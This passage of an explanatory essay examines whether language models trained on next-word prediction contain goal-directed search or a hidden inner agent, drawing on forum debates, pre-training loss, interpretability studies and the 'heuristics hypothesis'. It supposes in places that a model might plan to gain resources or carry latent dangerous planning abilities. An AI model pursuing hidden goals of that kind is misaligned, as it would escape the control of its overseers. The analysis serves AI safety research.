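Finding parts of a model that represent no goal, such as a neuron for even results, can't show that the whole model has none. No single instruction in a chess engine, such as "keep the larger of these two numbers", represents a goal either. The engine searches for a winning line because of how thousands of such instructions work together. dxu uses the example of NAND gates, very simple switches that can compute any function if someone connects enough of them.

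Even a system that does search may consider only a narrow range of options. In an online discussion from the time of GPT-2, one participant compared a language model with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue considers only options of the form "move this piece to that square", and he argued that a language model likewise considers only options of the form "this word comes next here". Deep Blue never plans how to get more computers, however much it plans chess moves, and a language model that plans which words come next could be limited in the same way.

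One reply in that discussion was that words differ from chess pieces because people with goals write them. To predict what a thief in a novel will do, a model may have to work out how the thief could open the safe. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* treats this as a practical concern, noting how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after training only on prediction.

Such a model would compare the thief's possible plans by how well they lead to an open safe, so it would meet the definition of goal-directed search. But the goal would belong to the thief, and the model would use the plan to choose the next word, much as a novelist works out a character's plan in order to write the scene. The argument that predicting people requires goal-directed search is therefore more convincing for simulated goals than for goals the model itself pursues across everything it writes. Simulated planning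 could still matter in practice, since someone could connect the model's output to real tools that carry out the plan.

The stronger idea is that a single capable agent sits inside the model and uses its abilities to predict text, as an actor uses them to play a part. Critics call this supposed agent a homunculus, or little man. In the debate about passwords, one critic said there was no evidence of a homunculus in GPT-4 or any other language model, and that more capable models did not look any more like one. The other side answered that those models were still far from human level, so agency might be what they were missing. None of the interpretability experiments described so far has found such an agent, but none was designed to look for one.

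The way pre-training works gives some reason to doubt that it would create one. For a passage with words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the model minimises

loss = −log p(w₁) − log p(w₂ | w₁) − log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) − …

During training, the model predicts each word from the preceding words in the original document. Suppose text is easier to predict after "perhaps" than after "obviously". Exaggerating the probability of "perhaps" wouldn't help, because training scores the model's next prediction after whichever word the writer used. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for steering the text towards something easier to predict.

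habryka describes such a model as a "1-token reasoner". A 2-token reasoner would consider every pair of next words and receive feedback on the pair as a whole, so it could learn to choose a first word for the sake of the second. He expected that joint training of this kind would lead to quite different cognition.

A commenter objected that multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of the whole text, so a model that samples from its predictions already samples from a distribution over complete texts. This is correct, but a model can have the right distribution over texts without ever choosing a word because of what will follow it. habryka replied that he was concerned with what training encourages the model to learn.

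The label "1-token" goes too far in one respect. dxu points out that the next word often depends on text from much earlier, and the pre-caching experiments showed that training can adjust the activations at one position to help with predictions at later ones. Pre-training therefore rewards internal preparation for later words, but it doesn't reward choosing outputs for their later effects. The planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku are compatible with this, because a model that has computed the likely rhyme can use it to predict the words before it.

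In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one reader asks whether a tool that gives advice should predict what happens if people follow the advice, or what happens if the tool displays it. In the second case, the forecast is one of the causes of the event. For example, a traffic app that recommends an empty road may cause that road to fill with traffic. This question doesn't arise when a model is trained to predict a document that already exists, but it would if developers trained the model on the consequences of its own answers.

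A language model's training objective doesn't describe what happens inside the network, so calling the model "just" a predictor doesn't settle whether superhuman prediction needs goal-directed search. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this to calling people just survival-and-reproduction machines. Evolution selected brains for reproduction, but someone solving an equation is thinking about the equation.

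The essay's main example is a study of how Claude predicts line breaks. To do this, the model must track how many characters are in the current line. It represents the count on a curve in a six-dimensional space and compares it with the full line length by rotating such curves. A separate feature for every count would take about 100 features for lines of 100 characters, and a single feature that grows with the count would be too imprecise. No one would have expected this mechanism from the token-prediction task alone.

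A network trained to predict may contain search, but it need not have the goal of predicting well, just as people need not want as many children as possible even though evolution selected for reproduction. Astral Codex Ten also argues that human brains learn largely by predicting what their senses will report next. Since people have goals, learning by prediction must be compatible with having them. But evolution also shaped human drives such as hunger, so the comparison can't show that prediction alone would produce goals.

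### Is everything a bag of heuristics?

A 2024 forum post proposed the "heuristics hypothesis", a deliberately strong generalisation from the small cases. The hypothesis is that neural networks consist entirely of heuristics whose outputs feed into further heuristics, and that nothing more is needed to explain what they do. A heuristic is a simple, interpretable function that the network learned from its training data, such as a logical test, an arithmetic operation or a lookup.

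Any computation can be described as a bag of heuristics if the bag is large enough. Comparing two numbers, adding them and storing a value all count as heuristics by this definition, and a program that searches through chess positions consists entirely of such operations. The hypothesis therefore can't conflict with search, so evidence for it can't be evidence against search.

The author called this the hypothesis's greatest weakness. He added that its testable part is the claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics. A critic answered that the claim doesn't follow from the definition, since logic gates are easy to understand but a computer made of billions of them is not. The author replied that he expected automated tools to help, and doubted that anybody would need to understand so many heuristics at once.

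The critic also suggested limits that would turn the idea into a real prediction. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others in earlier layers, pass on no more than 30 bits of information, and have fewer than five uses. The author conceded that the hypothesis didn't yet make many concrete predictions and agreed that such limits would make it stronger, but he preferred to wait for more experiments.

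Earlier studies suggest that limits like these could distinguish between networks. Neuron 421 in Othello-GPT might satisfy them, since the known part of its rule about A4 involves only a few other neurons and attention heads. Arithmetic in Llama3-8B seems less likely to satisfy them because it involves thousands of neurons, although Nikankin and colleagues didn't trace how many others each one depends on.

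The author would accept several different sets of heuristics as explanations of the same forward pass, as long as each was understandable and accounted for the output. This is sensible if the aim is to learn why a model gave an answer. But it means that a successful explanation in terms of heuristics doesn't rule out an equally successful one in terms of search, as the example of 8,051 shows.

He conceded even more in his remarks about AI safety, where he wrote that because heuristics can approximate any function, any kind of high-level behaviour could emerge from them as systems become more advanced. The hypothesis therefore doesn't support the inference that a superhuman predictor would have no goals. He thought the hypothesis gave less reason to expect sudden jumps in ability and more reason to expect models that are very good at some things and bad at others, though he held this view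 only a little more strongly than his other thoughts on the subject.

The author also warns of a streetlight effect in interpretability, where researchers tend to find what is easiest to detect. Simple rules are easier to recover than complex data structures, so evidence for simple rules will accumulate faster even if both are common. For example, if a network had equal numbers of heuristics and search mechanisms, and researchers could recognise half of the heuristics but only one in 20 of the search mechanisms, they would report ten heuristics for every search mechanism.

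The bias toward finding heuristics rather than search can't be calculated, because nobody knows how often current methods detect each. Jenner and colleagues needed carefully selected puzzles and a second, weaker network to find look-ahead in Leela, whereas a plot of a single neuron's activations can be enough to suggest a modulo rule. Researchers could estimate the bias by training networks known to contain search and checking how often their usual methods find it. Until then, finding few search mechanisms in language models is only weak evidence that such mechanisms are rare.

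A defender of the hypothesis can still say that it guides research. The author wants interpretability researchers to study simple computations directly, because he thinks they focus too much on cataloguing the features that pass between those computations. They could look for the letter rules that might explain GPT-4's results on shift ciphers, for example. This reason for using the hypothesis as a research method doesn't depend on whether models use only heuristics.

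### Predictors and trained agents

Most of the detailed evidence for heuristics comes from base models such as Llama3-8B or from networks trained only to predict moves. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception because it is a commercial assistant with further training. The argument about superhuman prediction concerns what predicting text requires, so behaviour that appears only after other kinds of training does not directly test it.

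In 2026, developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to act as agents over many steps. This training adds an incentive that pre-training lacked. The model writes its own text and its reward depends on how the whole attempt turns out, so an early choice can be rewarded for its later effects. If such an agent pursues a goal, the reward may have created that behaviour, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that the base model needed goals to predict text.

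It doesn't show that the base model lacked them either. habryka guesses that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might teach a model to repeat its current problem before forgetting it, a habit it would rarely learn from human text. He also suspects that machinery developed for predicting the next token could be easy to redirect towards longer tasks, though he says he can't make the argument explicit. In such a case, dxu would say that the base model had the dangerous capability all along.

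The amount of training needed to produce planning is evidence about whether the base model could already plan. A thousand examples could teach a model when to use an ability it already has, but they are unlikely to build a complicated planner from nothing. A long period of training could do either. Researchers with access to both the base model and the agent trained from it could find the components that the agent uses to compare outcomes, then patch the same components in the base model while it predicts ordinary text. If those components already compare outcomes in the base model, pre-training must have produced them. Removing them would then show how much they contribute to prediction, and on which tokens.
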